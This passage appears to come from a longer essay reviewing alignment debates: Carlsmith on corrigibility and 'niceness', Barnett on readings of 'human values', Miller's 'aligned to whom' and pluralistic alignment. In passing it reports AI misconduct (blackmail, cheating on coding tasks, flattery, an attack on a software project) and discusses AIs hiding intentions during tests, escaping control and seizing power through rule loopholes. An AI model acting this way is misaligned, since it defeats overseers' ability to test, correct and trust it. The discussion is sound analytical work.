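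The commenter who had defended population growth gave more credit to self-interest. Adam Smith's baker sells bread to make a living, and even a selfish baker avoids fraud, because customers find out and stop coming. If self-interest is mostly what keeps people decent, an AI could be safe without caring about us as long as it gained from dealing with us. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky expects people to have almost nothing to offer a vastly more powerful AI. If so, the AI would need some concern for people to be safe, though it still would not need to agree with them about the ideal future.

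Another commenter imagined a world where everybody wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. Each person's ideal would be terrible for the rest, yet they could all agree to build an AI that fed everyone. Each person's values would need to be included in what the AI did, but would not need to control it. Similarly, when Ben multiplies, he gets 41 per cent of his ideal if Ann sets aside just 5 units for beauty.

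In his next essay, Carlsmith separated the fear that AI will kill people and take what belongs to them from the fear that its values will shape the future into something worthless. People often combine the two. He imagined a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their money on paperclips and keep boxes of them in their garages. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. They would be safer to live with than a utilitarian with unlimited power, whose values are less strange but who might kill everyone because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

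Unlike the utilitarian, the sect respects other people's wishes and property. Carlsmith calls this niceness, and takes it to mean giving some weight to what others want simply because they want it. He doesn't claim that AIs will have it. Yudkowsky thinks it is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs won't have it by default. Niceness also doesn't remove the second fear. If the sect kept growing and legally bought almost everything, the future would still consist mostly of paperclips.

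### Whether human diversity makes the target wider

If many people with different values could each be trusted to shape an acceptable future, AI developers don't have to reproduce one exact set of values. They can aim for anywhere in the range those people's values span. The more those people differ, the wider that range is. Carlsmith noted that if extremal Goodhart doesn't apply between humans, this is a clue about how far it applies to AI. He later added that it is unclear whether the characters of current AI systems are far outside the human range.

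Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu offer some support for this. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed AI misconduct that they thought fitted their theory of alien drives, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitism and flattery. Barnett and colleagues replied that all of these are distinctly human. They also argued that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that were morally similar. But one reader objected that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, probably because of selfish preferences. This objection limits the whole argument, because the human range includes Hitler, and an AI within that range could still be a disaster. Human diversity therefore widens the range of acceptable AI values only by adding the values of people whom others could safely trust.

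People also vary more in some values than in others. They differ greatly in how much they value tradition, so an AI could take almost any position on tradition and agree with somebody. But hardly anyone would be content with a future that contained no conscious beings. An AI that didn't care about this would not be close enough to human values, however much people disagree about everything else.

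People's values have mostly proved acceptable while other people could keep them in check, but that is weak evidence about whose values would be acceptable without those limits.

How likely developers are to hit the target also depends on how well they can control what training produces. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. With little control, developers could miss even a wide target, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares see human variation as a warning.

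### Three readings of "human values"

Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics, had earlier questioned whether there is a single target. He was responding to a common argument that humans share a set of values, that these values are an extremely narrow target, and that an AI without them would be catastrophic. He thought "human values" could mean three things, and that the argument fails under each meaning.

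If "human values" means what individuals want for themselves, such as wealth and status for their own families, people do not share one set of values, and nearly all the sets that existed a century ago are gone. If it means the rules people use to get along, such as bans on murder and theft, the target for an AI's values isn't extremely narrow, because even aliens might invent such rules. If it means the tastes and customs of particular cultures, losing them would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

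A critic replied that an AI might follow the same rules without counting humans as persons, just as people have never applied the ban on murder to animals. Barnett answered that AIs will learn from human data and work within human institutions, where humans already have legal rights. He also noted that many people find it natural to care about animals, while hardly anyone cares about maximising paperclips. He claimed only that the target is not extremely narrow, not that AIs were certain to hit it.

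Barnett's list leaves out a fourth reading, concern for other people for their own sake. Most people have some of this concern, though the amount varies, and a powerful AI with none of it could well be catastrophic. So the common argument still holds on this reading if such concern is hard to train. The second reading is also less reassuring when an AI is very powerful. Like the clerk who cares only about money, it might follow the rules only while somebody could punish it.

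### An AI that accepts correction

All these arguments concern whether an AI would want the right kind of future. Carlsmith argued in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) that developers can avoid much of the problem by building a different kind of AI. He wrote it shortly before starting a job at Anthropic and spoke only for himself.

Carlsmith used Yudkowsky's distinction between a sovereign AI, which people would trust to run the future without accepting any correction, and a corrigible AI, which is willing to be corrected, retrained or shut down. He accepted for the sake of argument that a sovereign AI's values would have to be exactly right. Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would have a reason to take over the world, because it could do more good that way. Carlsmith thought developers should instead build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that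 these could be strange in many ways without being dangerous.

A sovereign chooses actions by their results, whereas a corrigible AI would reject some actions because of what they are. Carlsmith compared this to someone who refuses to lie, and who will tell the truth now even if it leads them to tell five lies later. An AI could likewise refuse to resist shutdown, without first calculating whether resistance would do more good. Such a rule removes some options, and the AI chooses among the rest on other grounds.

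He expects a filter to tolerate errors better than a goal does. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI may still reject every lie that would help it seize power. People's ideas of honesty differ a little too. If you trust Sally to be honest in an emergency, you have little reason to distrust Bob just because he would define honesty slightly differently.

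Carlsmith made the same point with image-recognition programs. A program may recognise cats in an alien way and still label most new photographs correctly. A slightly wrong concept of a cat causes more trouble if the program has to create the most catlike image possible, because its search will lead it to whatever the concept gets most wrong. Rejecting forbidden actions is more like labelling photographs. In the earlier example, Ann's strange preferences ruin Ben's future because she picks her favourite out of a million futures. They would do less damage if she only had to veto futures that involved stealing from him.

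### What Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show

An AI with alien motives will behave oddly in some situations. Carlsmith argued that this leads to catastrophe only if the odd behaviour is seizing power when the AI has a real opportunity to do so. An AI that produced nonsense at that moment would be useless but not dangerous. To show that alien motives would lead to catastrophe, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to establish what Carlsmith calls the fragility of corrigibility, the claim that if one set of criteria makes an advanced AI safe, a slightly different set that produces the same behaviour in training will probably lead the AI to seek power catastrophically. They would also have to explain why networks often cope well with data unlike any they were trained on.

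Yudkowsky could reply that he expects an AI's values to end up further from human values. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he said the 2025 book does not rely heavily on the fragility of value, because current methods are too crude to get that close. He and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training, simply because it would have more options. Carlsmith answered that developers might be able to make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. This would make its new situations less different from its training, but it only works if developers are patient and the AI doesn't hide its intentions during the tests.

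Two other problems are harder to avoid if the AI also has to achieve difficult long-term goals. One is that it may look for ways around its rules. An AI that won't lie might take control using only true statements. Making the AI more humanlike would not solve this, because a perfectly human sense of honesty would have the same loophole. The other is how much weight to give each rule. If the rule against lying is too weak, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, and if it is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is false.

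One commenter doubted that current training would instil such rules deeply, because it mostly rewards results and does little to create the pride in honesty that Byrnes described. Another said that good behaviour so far is weak evidence, because an AI that cared only about its reward would behave well until it could escape control.

Carlsmith had observed that when AIs misbehaved, it was mostly to finish a task or for some other recognisable purpose, and hardly ever for an alien long-term goal. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project fits that pattern, but it is also the kind of failure that his plan has to prevent. An AI can therefore fail to be corrigible without having alien goals, though the incident does not show that small differences in motives usually lead to such failures.

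Carlsmith called it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives. He hopes that moderately capable AIs will follow instructions about as well as those of 2025 did, and that people can use them to find a safer method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### "Aligned to whom?"

In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Geoffrey Miller asked whose instructions an AI should follow. He imagined a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Neither the robot nor a human butler could please all of them. An AI advising an army platoon has an even harder job, since the lieutenant, the soldiers, the nearby civilians and the enemy all want different things. Miller concluded that if humans aren't aligned with one another, it will be very hard to align an AI with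 humans in general.

Several readers answered that developers can start with what nearly everyone wants. One pointed out that curing someone's cancer is an uncontroversial use of AI. Another would be satisfied with an AI that obeyed the relevant human authority within the limits of international human rights law. Miller replied that agreement is rarer than people think. He said many people believe that death is natural and good, and might regard an AI that greatly extended life as evil. Some groups even want humanity to die out, and would call an AI aligned if it helped them.

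In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that when they call alignment hard, they mean it is hard to make a superintelligence that doesn't kill literally everyone. They expect that a large majority of people would choose survival over the death of all life on Earth, and say that nobody has to settle every question in moral philosophy before acting on that preference.

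Their answer works for extinction, where the few dissenters Miller mentions don't change the result. But it doesn't help the robot decide between the teenager and the grandparent, or settle who should control an AI that kills nobody. The question of control becomes more urgent if developers succeed in making AI corrigible, because a perfectly obedient AI would help a dictator as much as it would help a doctor.

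### Ways to handle the remaining disagreement

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to build AI that serves people who disagree. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three forms this could take. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a disputed question, adapt to the values of a particular user or community, or give different answers in the same proportions as a chosen population does. Someone would still have to decide which answers are reasonable, how far a user may change the model, or whose opinions it should reflect. The second form would suit the Brazilian and the Briton who disagree about how free a teenager should be, because each could have a model that agreed with them. It would not help where only one outcome is possible, as with the valley that half the town wants to flood.

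In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious solution, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed. If people's values did not converge on reflection, the AI might have little to act on.

Readers of Miller's essay raised further problems with combining everyone's values. It is unclear whether small children should count as much as adults, or whether people who have thought longer about ethics should count for more. Some people want others to suffer, and an AI would need a reason to exclude that wish. One reader imagined that an AI correctly calculated what humanity would want after ideal reflection, but a department at Google decided the result looked too Western and adjusted it by hand. It would be hard to prove the department wrong,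 because the calculation would be the only evidence of what people would want after such reflection.
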